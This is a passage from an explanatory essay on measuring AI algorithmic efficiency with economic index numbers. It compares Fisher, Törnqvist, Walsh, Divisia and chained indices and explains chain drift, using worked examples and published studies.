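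This result covers a wide range of preferences because the six weights let the function match the value, slopes and curvature of any smooth homogeneous function at a chosen point, and curvature governs substitution. Diewert calls such a function flexible, and he calls an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible function. Fisher had used "superlative" more loosely, for formulas whose results came close to his ideal index on his own data. The constant-elasticity function is flexible for two skills but not for three, because every pair must have the same elasticity, so it can't describe a developer for whom reasoning replaces text prediction but complements agentic work.

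The Törnqvist index is also superlative. It is exact when the logarithm of the minimum compute needed to reach a given value is a quadratic function of the logarithms of the compute requirements. This holds even if value isn't homogeneous, in which case the index gives the gain at the geometric mean of the values reached at the two dates. This is an advantage for AI, where homogeneity is the hardest assumption to defend.

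### What an exact index requires

Both indices need shares at both dates, so statistical offices can publish them only after a delay, or not at all, as the IMF notes. An analyst with only the old shares can use them to weight a geometric average. This average is 5.3 in the running example, and it is exact only if the elasticity is 1.

The indices are also exact only if the objective stays constant and developers choose optimally, and neither formula shows when these conditions fail. For the developer who kept the old proportions out of habit, the Fisher index is 1.6, the same as with either basket, although 2.5 was possible.

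The third requirement is that the flexible function behaves sensibly at the compute requirements of both dates. For example, it mustn't imply negative amounts of a skill. Diewert warns that statisticians generally don't know where this holds, and that an exact index may stop being exact after large changes in prices and quantities.

The Fisher index is exact in theory for two skills that are perfect substitutes, but this guarantees little, because the proof assumes that the developer uses both skills at both dates. A developer will do that only if the skills have the same multiplier. Otherwise, the developer drops the skill with the smaller multiplier.

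### A test with known answers

The earlier two-skill case makes a good test, because we can calculate its true gain for any constant elasticity. The skills start with equal shares and have multipliers of 1 and 4:

| Elasticity | True gain | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.46 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 2.53 | 2.83 |

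At an elasticity of 2, the fast skill ends with 80 percent of the compute. Fisher gives √(1.6 × 3.4) = 2.33, which is 7 percent too low, and Törnqvist gives 4^0.65 = 2.46, which is 2 percent too low. Each of the two baskets is off by 36 percent. For elasticities between 0 and 2, both formulas remove most of the substitution bias without an estimate of the elasticity. Both are far off for perfect substitutes, shown in the bottom row.

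A third superlative index, which the economist Correa Walsh proposed in 1901, uses a single basket containing the geometric mean of the old and new amounts of each skill. With 100 units of compute at each date and an elasticity of 2, the amounts are 50 and 50 at the old date and 20 and 320 at the new one. The Walsh basket has 31.6 units of the slow skill and 126.5 of the fast one. It takes 158.1 units of compute with the old algorithms and 63.2 with the new ones, a ratio of exactly 2.5.

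Fisher is always correct for a constant elasticity of 0, Törnqvist for 1 and Walsh for 2. Fisher is also correct at 1 in the table because the starting shares are equal. Choosing a formula is therefore a weak guess about the elasticity, although the guess hardly matters when the multipliers are close.

### Why the formulas agree only for small changes

Diewert shows that superlative indices approximate each other to the second order around a point where nothing has changed between the two dates. The old-basket and new-basket indices approximate each other only to the first order. If the gaps between the skills' multipliers are already small, halving them cuts the difference between the old-basket and new-basket indices to about a quarter, and the difference between Fisher and Törnqvist to about an eighth or less. As the gaps widen, the difference between superlative indices grows faster than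 the gaps do.

The next table keeps the elasticity at 2 and the starting shares equal, but widens the gap between the two gains. It adds the Fisher and Törnqvist indices to the two measured cases from earlier, general knowledge against mathematics (7.5 and 11) and reasoning training (1 and 10). The 100 in the table is the top of Epoch AI's range for reasoning training.

| Multipliers | Old basket | New basket | True gain | Fisher | Törnqvist |
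|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 and 11 | 8.92 | 9.58 | 9.25 | 9.24 | 9.25 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 and 100 | 2.0 | 99 | 50.5 | 14 | 31 |

In the top row, any of the formulas is accurate enough. In the bottom row, the Törnqvist index is more than twice the Fisher index, and both are well below the true gain. Törnqvist is closer to the true gain throughout this table, but only because the skills are substitutes. With multipliers of 1 and 100 and an elasticity of 0, Fisher gives the true gain of 2.0, while Törnqvist gives 3.2.

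The disagreement also appears in price data. The IMF's *Price Indices Using an Artificial Data Set* compares formulas on invented figures for eight commodities over five periods, during which the price of traditional services doubles and the price of high-technology goods falls to a fifth of its starting level. The old-basket price index ends 27 percent above the new-basket one. Four superlative indices, each comparing the last period directly with the first, range from 1.45 for Fisher to 1.54 for Törnqvist, a spread of 6.5 percent. The IMF suspects that Fisher is too low here because the new-basket index lowers it.

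A spread of 6.5 percent is tolerable, but it came from prices that diverged only 10-fold. Diewert expects superlative indices to agree closely for annual series with smooth changes, but warns that they may not for comparisons between countries or for monthly data. A comparison of AI algorithms several years apart is more like these harder cases.

### Multipliers of 4 and 1,000

Suppose one skill improves 4-fold and another 1,000-fold, while their shares of compute move from 90 and 10 percent to 50 percent each. The old basket gives 1 ÷ (0.90 ÷ 4 + 0.10 ÷ 1,000), or 4.4. The new basket gives 0.50 × 4 + 0.50 × 1,000, or 502. The Fisher index is 47 and the Törnqvist index is 21. A multiplier of 1,000 is not absurd, since Davidson and colleagues estimated an even larger one for instruction-following.

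Fisher and Törnqvist both belong to a larger family, which has one formula for each value of a number *r*, called the order:

*multiplier of order r = [sum of (new share × multiplier^(r/2)) ÷ sum of (old share × multiplier^(−r/2))]^(1/r)*

Order 2 is Fisher, and the formula approaches Törnqvist as *r* approaches 0. Every order other than 0 is exact for a flexible function of its own, so there are infinitely many superlative indices. Barnett and Choi (2006), in *Operational identification of the complete class of superlative index numbers*, proved that the class extends beyond this family too. One of their additions is the Sato–Vartia index, a geometric average whose weights come from the logarithmic mean of each skill's old and new shares. Here is how much these formulas differ on the same two skills:

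| Formula | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|
| Sato–Vartia | 17.5 |
| Törnqvist | 21 |
| Walsh | 25 |
| Order 1 | 37 |
| Fisher (order 2) | 47 |
| Order 10 | 60 |

According to Diewert, Robert Hill's 2006 paper *Superlative Index Numbers: Not All of Them Are Super* showed that the second-order agreement breaks down as the order goes to plus or minus infinity, where the underlying function stops being flexible. As the order rises, the shares matter less, and the formula approaches the geometric mean of the largest and smallest multipliers. Here that is √(4 × 1,000), or about 63, even if developers hardly used the fast skill.

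Diewert advises keeping to small orders, and the IMF says that orders between 0 and 2 will generally agree closely. But order 0 is the Törnqvist index and order 2 is the Fisher index, and here they differ by a factor of 2.3, so the advice doesn't determine which index to use for gaps of this size.

The formulas disagree because each implies a different demand curve between the same two endpoints. *The elasticity of substitution of superlative price indices* (Frenger, 2005) shows how to compute the elasticity implicit in each formula and applies the method to Norwegian consumer prices. With two skills, the preferences for which Fisher is exact have an elasticity of 9 at the old date and 1 at the new one. For Törnqvist, the elasticity goes from 1.8 to 1.3. If the elasticity is constant, it must be about 1.4, and the true gain is 17.5. The Sato–Vartia index gives the same result because it is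 exact for any constant elasticity.

An elasticity that starts at 9 seems implausible for most pairs of skills, which is a reason to distrust the Fisher index's value of 47. Fisher also depends more on the multiplier that is hardest to measure. If that multiplier is 2,000 instead of 1,000, Fisher rises by 41 percent and Törnqvist by 23 percent. Since the Törnqvist index doesn't need homogeneity either, it seems the better default when AI skills have gained by very different factors, except where developers need the skills in nearly fixed proportions. But the choice between 17.5 and 21 still depends on a guess about the demand curve, and the data strictly support only the range from 4.4 to 502.

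Compute shares from more points in time would narrow this range better than a better formula could. When the fast skill had improved 10 times as much as the slow one, on its way to 250 times, its share of compute would have been 48 percent under Fisher's implied demand curve, 27 percent under Törnqvist's and 22 percent with a constant elasticity. A laboratory that had recorded its compute by skill at that point could tell which of the three was closest.

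## Chained and Divisia indices

A laboratory that has recorded its compute shares at several dates can build a chained index, in which each link compares two neighbouring dates.

### The chain for the running example

The running example has three dates, so its chain has two links. For each step, the old-basket and new-basket links are the bounds derived earlier from Konüs's theorem. The chained index is the product of the links, so the old-basket chained index is 2.16 × 2.86 = 6.2.

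| Formula | Date 0 to date 1 | Date 1 to date 2 | Chained | Direct, date 0 to date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old basket | 2.16 | 2.86 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| New basket | 2.60 | 5.20 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Fisher | 2.37 | 3.85 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Törnqvist | 2.34 | 3.86 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

Chaining raises the old-basket index by almost a third because the second link starts from the date 1 basket, in which agentic work takes 20 percent of the compute, just as agentic work begins its 8-fold gain. The new-basket index barely changes, because chaining affects only its first link, where the date 1 and date 2 baskets give almost the same gain. The two indices differ by a factor of 2.9 in the direct comparison and 2.2 in the chain.

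The Fisher chain also gives a single figure for the acceleration. The gain per step grows by a factor of 1.6, from 2.37 to 3.85, whereas the fixed baskets' results ranged from no acceleration to a doubling. The steps are comparable only if every link uses the same formula, because a change of formula between links would look like a change of pace.

Oulton's *Index Numbers* (2006) distinguishes the base of an index from its reference date, two dates that people often confuse. The base is the date that supplies the weights, and it determines how the index behaves. The reference date is when the series equals 1, and anyone may move it for convenience. A chained index has a reference date but no single base. At date 3, the analyst adds a link without changing the earlier ones, so the gain for the first step stays at 2.37 unless someone corrects the underlying data.

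A chained index can differ from a fixed-base one even when compute shares are constant, although Oulton notes that it is tempting to think otherwise. Suppose two skills each take half the compute at every date. One never improves, and the other improves 4-fold in each of two steps. The chained old-basket index is 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, while the fixed date 0 basket gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 16) = 1.88. By date 2 the fast skill's half of the compute produces 16 times as much as it did at date 0, but the date 0 basket still contains the original amount.

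Chaining gives up the link to a specific basket of work. An old-basket multiplier of 4.7 means that a particular list of work now takes 4.7 times less compute, and a sceptic could check this by running the list with both sets of algorithms. The chained multiplier of 9.1 is not the gain for any basket that developers used, since the baskets of the three dates came to need 4.7, 7.4 and 13.6 times less compute between date 0 and date 2. In output statistics, the same loss means that the components of a chained total don't add up to it. Oulton works through an invented economy in which one product grows 2 percent a year and another grows 22 percent while its relative price falls. Twenty-five years after the reference year, the two components sum to nearly nine times the chained total.

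### Why shorter links bring the baskets together

The old and new baskets give different results because developers change what they use between the two dates. Over a short link, usage changes only slightly, and the skills' multipliers don't diverge much. The gap between the two baskets in one link depends on the product of these two changes. Halving the length of a link therefore cuts its gap to about a quarter but doubles the number of links, so the gap over the whole period falls by about half.

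The pair of skills with multipliers of 4 and 1,000 shows how much this can help. Compared directly, the baskets gave 4.4 and 502, and the Fisher and Törnqvist indices differed by a factor of more than two. Suppose now that both skills improve steadily and that the elasticity of substitution is constant at about 1.4, so that the true gain is 17.5. A laboratory that had recorded its shares along the way would get:

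| Links | Old basket | New basket | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 502 | 47 | 21 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 158 | 30 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 54 | 21 | 17.7 |

With four links the Törnqvist index is within about 1 percent of the true gain, and the Fisher index has gone from nearly three times too high to about a fifth too high. The choice of formula matters less with each extra date. The old-basket and new-basket indices are still far apart at four links, so chaining old baskets alone would still give a poor estimate for skills as unequal as these. Shorter links also can't correct for a developer's poor choices. If a developer keeps fixed proportions out of habit, the index is the same at every frequency.

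The IMF advises chaining when neighbouring dates resemble each other more than distant dates do, because the baskets then agree closely at each link. Algorithms should meet this condition from year to year, since developers rarely forget a better method. Monthly compute shares may not meet it, because they can jump when a large training run starts and drop back when it ends. Chaining through such bounces can leave an error, called chain drift, even after all the values have returned to their starting points.

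### The Divisia index

In 1925 the economist François Divisia took the limit in which the links become infinitely short. His derivation starts from the total compute at one moment:

*total compute = sum of (compute per unit of a skill × amount of that skill)*

Each term is a product, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. The growth rate of the total is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their compute shares. Total growth therefore splits into two sums:

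*growth of total compute = sum of (share × growth of compute per unit) + sum of (share × growth of amount)*

Divisia took one sum as the change in prices, which here means compute requirements, and the other as the change in quantities. A skill's multiplier rises exactly as fast as its compute per unit falls, so reversing the sign of the sum for requirements gives the index:

*growth rate of the overall multiplier = sum of (compute share × growth rate of the skill's multiplier)*

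The sum for amounts is the growth of output. Rearranging the equation shows that output grows at the growth rate of physical compute plus that of the overall multiplier, which is the definition of effective compute in growth rates. This relation holds exactly in continuous time. With separate dates, output and efficiency indices still satisfy it exactly if both use the Fisher formula, but only approximately if both use the Törnqvist formula.

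In the running example it is easiest to count growth in doublings per step. Text prediction improves by 1 doubling per step throughout and reasoning by 2. Agentic work improves by 1 doubling in the first step and 3 in the second. If each skill improves steadily within a step, the growth rate of the overall multiplier at date 0 is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.15 doublings. The same sum at the other dates gives:

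| Moment | Growth of the overall multiplier, in doublings per step |
|---|---|
| Date 0 | 1.15 |
| Just before date 1 | 1.30 |
| Just after date 1 | 1.70 |
| Date 2 | 2.20 |

The Divisia index adds up this rate over time, which gives the area under its curve. The curve is unobserved between the dates, so the analyst has to assume its shape there. The Törnqvist formula uses a straight line between each pair of dates. The area is (1.15 + 1.30) ÷ 2 = 1.225 doublings for the first step and (1.70 + 2.20) ÷ 2 = 1.95 for the second. The total of 3.175 doublings is a multiplier of 2^3.175, or 9.0, which is the chained Törnqvist index given earlier.

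The table also shows how large the error could be. If developers had kept their old shares until the end of each step, the total would be 1.15 + 1.70 = 2.85 doublings, a multiplier of 7.2. If they had switched at the start of each step, it would be 1.30 + 2.20 = 3.50 doublings, or 11.3. As long as each skill improves steadily within a step and its share moves in one direction, the Divisia index lies between 7.2 and 11.3. Also recording the shares in the middle of each step would narrow this range.

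Economists disagree about how far the Divisia index settles the choice of index. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, argues that it is the ideal that real indices should approximate. Choosing a superlative index means choosing its order *r*, for which he sees no good grounds, and the Divisia index avoids that choice. It also gives the same result whether one combines all the skills at once or first combines some of them into a group. The Törnqvist chain nearly does so too. In the running example, it gives 9.03 when all the skills are combined at once and 9.05 when reasoning and agentic work are grouped first. To the objection that people don't make decisions continuously, Oulton replies that physicists model heat as if matter were continuous, although they know that it consists of molecules.

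The IMF is less enthusiastic about the Divisia index because it doesn't determine which formula a statistician should use. Divisia's own way of applying his index to separate dates leads to the old-basket formula, but the economist Ragnar Frisch pointed out in 1936 that working backwards from the later date is equally valid and leads to the new-basket formula. Shortening the interval between dates also has limits, because purchases happen at separate moments and the data become erratic over very short periods.

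Both points seem right, and the IMF's matters more for AI at present. With yearly records, the choice of formula still matters whenever gains differ by large factors across skills. Oulton's argument is a good reason to collect shares more often, but not so often that single training runs dominate them.

### The order of the gains

The chained and direct Törnqvist indices differ by 13 percent in the running example, 9.0 against 8.0. Suppose agentic work had gained 8-fold in the first step and 2-fold in the second, with every other number unchanged. The costs and shares at date 0 and date 2 would be exactly the same, so every direct index would be the same. The chained indices would not:

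| Agentic gains, first step then second | Old basket | New basket | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 8 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 4, then 4 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 8, then 2 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

The efficiency of agentic work rises 16-fold in every row. Most of that gain comes while agentic work takes 20 to 40 percent of the compute in the top row, and 5 to 20 percent in the bottom row. A chained index weights each gain by the skill's share of compute at the time, so late gains in a growing skill count for more than early ones. When the gains come evenly, the chained Törnqvist index equals the direct Törnqvist index.

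Economists call this path dependence, because the index for two dates depends on what happened between them. No sensible formula avoids it completely. The IMF reports a proof that, under weak conditions, the only index that always gives the same answer chained and direct is a geometric average of the individual price changes with weights that never change. An efficiency index of this kind would ignore compute shares, so a skill that nobody uses could count as much as one that takes half the compute.

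Whether the difference between 9.0 and 7.1 is an error depends on the question. It is a problem for a forecaster who wants to know how far costs fell between the two dates, because the same fall gives two answers. Someone who wants to know how much developers benefited as the gains arrived may accept both figures. Developers who hardly used agents in the first step got little immediate benefit from the 8-fold gain in agentic work, and by the time they used agents heavily, that gain had already happened.

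### Hulten's condition

Hulten (1973), *Divisia index numbers*, is the standard reference on when a Divisia index is path-independent. According to Oulton, a Divisia price index is path-independent if a single homothetic utility function can explain the consumer's behaviour. Homothetic means that the mix of purchases depends only on relative prices, not the size of the budget. The homogeneity assumption in Konüs's theorem guarantees this. For a producer, the condition is constant returns to scale. Both versions assume that people choose optimally.

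The reason involves *c*, the least compute that produces one unit of value. When a developer chooses optimally, a skill's compute share equals the percentage by which *c* rises if that skill's requirement rises by 1 percent. The share-weighted sum of the growth rates is then the rate at which *c* falls. Adding this up over time gives the total fall in *c*, which depends only on where *c* started and ended.

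The Divisia index then equals the true gain that Konüs defined. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) makes the same connection for consumption, where the Konüs index is a Divisia index when utility is homogeneous of degree one, but not in general.

Swapping the agentic gains violates the condition because the developers' shares at date 1 stayed the same whether the agentic gain by then was 2 or 8. If developers instead start from the date 0 shares and respond optimally to the gains, with the elasticity of 3 that we calculated earlier from the end dates, the true gain is 8.0. The Törnqvist chain gives 8.1 with agentic gains of 2 and then 8, and 8.3 with gains of 8 and then 2. The remaining difference arises because two links only approximate the Divisia index, and it would disappear as the links became shorter.

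If a large gap between a chained and a direct index persists when the links get shorter, something other than cost has been moving the shares. Demand may have changed, a growing budget may have changed the mix, or the developer may not be choosing optimally. The gap in the running example is consistent with the shift in demand towards agentic work that seemed likely earlier.

For AI the condition probably fails in both versions. Homogeneity is as doubtful here as it was for Konüs's theorem, and Gundlach and colleagues found that compute savings depend on scale, which is incompatible with constant returns. Oulton developed modified Divisia indices that hold utility at one chosen level and don't depend on the path. An AI version would need to separate the effect of a bigger budget on compute shares from the effect of skills needing less compute, and the published data on shares are too sparse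 for that.

### A chained price index at the Bank of Canada

Economists have already used chained price indices for AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, estimates how fast US AI production has grown. To convert inference spending into a quantity, Korinek and McKelvey needed a price index that accounts for improvements in models.

Korinek and McKelvey used weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models. The data cover tiers of models grouped by measured intelligence, with the lowest price of a million input tokens in each tier. For each pair of neighbouring months, they calculated a Fisher price index over the tiers that already existed in the earlier month, so a new tier joins the index a month late. Multiplying the monthly links gave a trend fall of 97 percent a year, so after a year a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens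 at a given level of capability.

Newer models' responses to benchmark questions have also been getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so a buyer needs more tokens for the same job. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves a 16-fold gain, a fall of 94 percent a year. This correction is a single average for all tiers. Reasoning models lengthen their answers far more than ordinary ones do, so the true correction is probably larger for some kinds of work and smaller for others.

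The index is fully chained, with a symmetric formula and short links. But its items are tiers of general capability, whereas the items in the running example are skills. It can track buyers who move from one tier to another, but it can't show whether coding became cheaper faster than translation within a tier, because both have the same price there.

It also follows the cheapest model in each tier, which assumes that buyers switch as soon as a cheaper model appears, though many don't. This may be one reason the fall is so much steeper than the 40 percent a year that Zhu found in *The Price of Intelligence* after adjusting for capability.

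For training, Korinek and McKelvey use a single gain of 3-fold a year instead of a chained index. They take this figure from Ho and colleagues' study of pre-training and apply it to all compute for research and development. It is not weighted by skill and doesn't change over time. The uncertainty of the original estimate also affects about half of the AI economy, since Korinek and McKelvey assume, for lack of data, that inference and research each take about half of the compute.

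Their results allow a rough conversion into compute multipliers. In 2024, quality-adjusted output grew 39-fold for inference and 8.8-fold for training, while physical compute grew 3.1-fold. Dividing output growth by compute growth gives a gain of about 12.5-fold for inference and 2.8-fold for training. The inference figure depends on their assumption that sellers' profit margins stayed about the same.

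The way they combine the two matters as much as the chain does. They report that total output grew 23.9-fold, which is the plain average of 39 and 8.8. This corresponds to a new-basket index:

| Formula for combining inference and training | Overall multiplier, 2024 | Growth of output, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New basket, as in the paper | 7.7 | 23.9-fold |
| Old basket | 4.6 | 14.4-fold |
| Fisher | 5.9 | 18.5-fold |

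A Fisher index would have put output growth about a fifth lower in 2024, and lower by a similar proportion in 2025. Over the two years, the paper's method gives a 567-fold increase, compared with 343-fold using the Fisher index. Both figures support the paper's main conclusion that growth has been extraordinarily fast, but the choice of index would matter to anyone using the number in a forecast.

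The single figure for training has a similar effect. The range that Cunningham and colleagues list for all stages goes up to a 10-fold efficiency gain. If better algorithms had made training 10 times as efficient, total output would have grown about 35-fold by the paper's method.

Korinek and McKelvey use a chained Fisher index for what they call real AI GDP, the value that the AI sector adds after subtracting inputs such as electricity and labour. With 2023 set at 100, the index reaches 2,700 in 2024 and 74,445 in 2025, while AI GDP in current dollars rises 6-fold, from $42 billion to $251 billion. They warn that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. An index over benchmark tiers measures what a fixed score costs, so it cannot show whether users gain 16 times as much value per dollar, whichever formula it uses.

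### Daily links over machine-learning benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built a chained index from scores instead of prices. Their data come from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and cover 8,858 task-dataset combinations. They compare their method to the one used for stock market indices such as the S&P 500, whose members also change over time.

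Each day is a link. For every combination with a new record that day, they calculate the percentage improvement over the previous best. They average these improvements, weighting each by the number of results that researchers have ever submitted for that combination. Then they scale the average down, because most combinations don't improve on a given day. The index is the running product of the daily links:

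*daily link = 1 + average improvement × (number of improvements that day ÷ number of combinations added in the past year)*

Suppose two records fall on the same day, one by 10 percent on a test with 30 results and another by 2 percent on a test with 10. The weighted average is (30 × 10 + 10 × 2) ÷ 40 = 8 percent. If researchers had added 400 combinations in the past year, the link would be 1 + 0.08 × 2 ÷ 400 = 1.0004.

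Douglas and Verstyuk call this a renewing index because its divisor counts only the past year's additions. A variant divides by every combination ever added. They prefer the renewing version because obsolete tests permanently slow the variant. By their measure, progress on benchmarks has doubled about every two and a half to three years.

The renewing index is chained in form because it compares neighbouring dates, updates its weights and multiplies the links. Unlike a fixed basket of benchmarks, it can handle new and retired tests without a chosen base year.

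However, its weights are very different from compute shares. They measure how much attention researchers have given a test, and because they count every result ever submitted, a once-popular test keeps a large weight as long as someone still improves on it. In a chained price index, an item's weight would shrink as buyers moved on.

The scaling factor isn't a true proportion, because its numerator counts improvements on all tests, old and new, while its denominator counts only recently added tests. As a result, if researchers created half as many new benchmarks but kept breaking records at the same rate, the measured rate of progress would double.

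The links also measure scores, which don't convert to compute at a fixed rate. A rise in accuracy from 50 to 55 percent counts the same as a rise from 90 to 99 percent, though the second removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors and would usually take far more compute. The doubling time of two and a half to three years therefore can't be compared with the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found for text prediction. Turning the renewing index into an index of efficiency would require replacing each percentage improvement with the corresponding compute multiplier and each count of results with a compute share.

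## Chain drift and ways to limit it

Douglas and Verstyuk's index has a link for every day, so it multiplies thousands of numbers together, and small errors in the links can compound into a large one. The clearest example is chain drift, in which an index doesn't return to its starting value even though all costs have returned to theirs.

### A cost that falls and comes back

Suppose two skills, A and B, each receive half of developers' compute at date 0. The compute needed for A stays constant, while the compute needed for B falls by three quarters by date 1 and returns to its initial level by date 2. Developers give B 80 percent of their compute at date 1, when it needs less, and 30 percent at date 2. The algorithms are as efficient at date 2 as at date 0, so an accurate index for the whole period would equal 1.

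The first link of the chained old-basket index is 1 ÷ (0.50 + 0.50 ÷ 4) = 1.6. The second link uses the date 1 shares and a multiplier of 1/4 for B, which gives 1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 4) = 0.29. The product is 0.47, as if algorithms had lost more than half their efficiency.

| Chained formula | Date 0 to date 1 | Date 1 to date 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old basket | 1.60 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| New basket | 3.40 | 0.78 | 2.64 |
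| Fisher | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| Törnqvist | 2.46 | 0.47 | 1.15 |

A direct comparison of date 2 with date 0 gives 1 by every formula, because both skills' multipliers are 1.

The old-basket chain drifts because B has half the compute when its compute requirement falls but four-fifths when the requirement rises again, so the loss gets more weight than the gain. The chain never uses B's share at date 2, so it would give 0.47 even if developers immediately returned that share to 50 percent.

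The Törnqvist chain drifts for a different reason. B's average share is 65 percent in the first link and 55 percent in the second, so the product of the links is 4^0.65 ÷ 4^0.55 = 4^0.10, or 1.15. B's 80 percent share at date 1 counts equally in both links and cancels out, so the drift depends only on the difference between B's shares at dates 0 and 2, when its cost was the same. If the share had returned to 50 percent, there would have been no drift.

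A superlative chain can therefore drift when the shares respond to something other than current costs. In supermarkets, the usual reason is stockpiling. Shoppers buy a lot during a sale, then less than usual while they use up what they bought, which produces the pattern of 50, 80 and 30 percent. A developer could similarly run a year's worth of agentic jobs while agentic work is cheap.

Late responses cause drift in the opposite direction. If B's share had risen from 50 to 60 and then to 70 percent, because developers were slow to notice both that it had become cheap and that it no longer was, the Törnqvist chain would have ended at 4^−0.10, or 0.87.

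The error also builds up over repeated cycles. Suppose B's share recovers to 50 percent at date 3 with no change in costs. That link is exactly 1, so the next period of low costs starts from a chain that is already 15 percent too high. After five such cycles, the Törnqvist chain is at 2.0 and the old-basket chain is at 0.02.

### Why more links can make it worse

Shorter links bring the old and new baskets closer together when gains and shares move steadily in one direction. Alterman, Diewert and Feenstra proved that the chained and direct Törnqvist indices are equal if log prices and shares all change linearly over time.

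When there is a bounce, adding links makes a chained index less accurate. An analyst who had recorded only dates 0 and 2 would have got the right answer, and adding date 1 creates the whole error. Each extra link brings in any temporary movement at that date, along with shares that hadn't yet settled.

The economist Gregory Kurtzon gives an extreme example in which two goods have equal shares of spending and swap prices every period, one costing $1 and the other $2. The average of the two price ratios is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, so a chained old-basket price index shows 25 percent inflation in every period, although prices have no upward trend. If the goods were skills, the chain would show efficiency falling by a fifth at every link.

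### What economists have measured

Chain drift can be severe in supermarket data. In *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) used records of more than 300 million purchases that British households scanned at home between 2012 and 2019. The purchases covered about 300,000 barcodes for food, drink, toiletries and similar goods. A monthly chained Törnqvist index fell 16 percent over the eight years. A Törnqvist index that compared prices directly with the first month rose about 3 percent, and an index that estimates all 96 months together rose 2.5 percent.

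A 16 percent fall in British grocery prices over those years is not believable, and the results were worse in some individual categories. The chained index fell by more than half in ten of the 178 categories and rose by more than 20 percent in nine. With quarterly links, the gap was smaller but still considerable. The direct comparison is also imperfect because products come and go. In the median category, only 32 percent of spending in the last month went on products that shoppers had also bought in the first.

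Drift is much smaller in the US consumer price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, also publishes a version with monthly Törnqvist links. Cage, Williams and Church (2021), in *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, recalculated this version for December 1999 to December 2017. They put the drift at 0.11 percent a year, or 2.1 percent over the period, during which the index rose about 40 percent. An old-basket index with monthly links drifted upwards by about 1 percent a year on average. Upward drift in a price index corresponds to downward drift in a multiplier, so this is the same direction as the 0.47 above.

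Some parts of the US index drift a lot. The chained index for fresh fruit fell 24 percent over the 18 years, while the direct index rose 37 percent. But 89 percent of the 70 product groups that BLS tested had a chained index within 10 percent of the direct one.

The two studies' results probably differ because they chained data at different levels of detail. Fox and colleagues chained individual barcodes, whose prices jump with every promotion. Cage and colleagues chained broad categories, in which most promotions average out. An efficiency index with a few broad skills is more like the index Cage and colleagues studied, while one that chains single benchmarks or single models is more like the one Fox and colleagues studied.

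Drift doesn't need sales or stockpiling. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024), in *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, a working paper from BEA, studied electronics sold in US shops from 2011 to 2020. They compared monthly chained Törnqvist indices with a single regression over all the months:

| Goods | Chained Törnqvist, yearly change | Regression over all months, yearly change |
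|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −26.9% | −17.5% |
| Tablets | −16.7% | −13.8% |
| Notebook computers | −15.7% | −7.6% |
| Desktop computers | −11.6% | −5.7% |
| Calculators | 0.0% | +1.2% |
| Dot matrix printers | +0.5% | +0.2% |

Over almost ten years, the two television figures compound to a 22-fold and a 7-fold fall in price. They differ because a new television's share of spending climbs while it is expensive, then shrinks when it is cheap and newer models take over. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler show algebraically that a chained index falls faster than the regression whenever a product's share rises while its price is above its lifetime average and falls while its price is below it. Calculators and printers don't follow this pattern, and their indices differ much less. The data are raw and the regression has weaknesses, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

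Ehemann's 2005 BEA paper, *Chain Drift in Leading Superlative Indexes*, is the most direct evidence for choosing between the two main superlative formulas. Ehemann found, both in theory and in data, that the Törnqvist index tends to drift less than the Fisher index, although Fisher ends slightly closer to 1 in the two-skill example.

Data errors are another reason to prefer Törnqvist. In one month of the British data, the recorded quantities of three flavoured-milk products changed sharply, possibly because the unit of measurement had changed, while spending on them stayed almost the same. An index built from Fisher comparisons fell 43 percent that month, and one built from Törnqvist comparisons fell 2.5 percent. The Törnqvist formula uses shares of spending, which the error barely affected.

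### How an AI series could drift

Nobody appears to have measured chain drift in an index of AI efficiency, so this part is inference from the evidence on prices. In one respect, an AI index should be less prone to drift than a grocery price index. Developers keep methods that work, so the compute truly needed for a skill should almost never rise after it falls. Measured requirements can still rise and fall.

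Noisy scores are one cause of chain drift. Suppose skills A and B each receive half the compute throughout. A fluke result makes B look twice as efficient at date 1, and a better test corrects this at date 2. The old-basket chain gives 1.33 × 0.67 = 0.89, and ten such flukes would bring it down to about 0.3 with no change in any algorithm. The Fisher and Törnqvist chains return exactly to 1, but only because the compute shares did not change. If a developer believed the fluke, moved compute to B and moved it back late, those chains would drift too.

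New releases also sometimes score lower than their predecessors. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 fell from 126.2 for the March 2023 version to 121.9 for the June version, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 142.3 in May 2025 to 140.5 in June. The 90 percent intervals overlap in both cases, so the declines may be noise, and they concern overall capability, not a single skill. But an index that always follows the newest release would record a fall and later a recovery. Using the best algorithm available at each date would avoid this, because a better algorithm remains available after a worse one is released.

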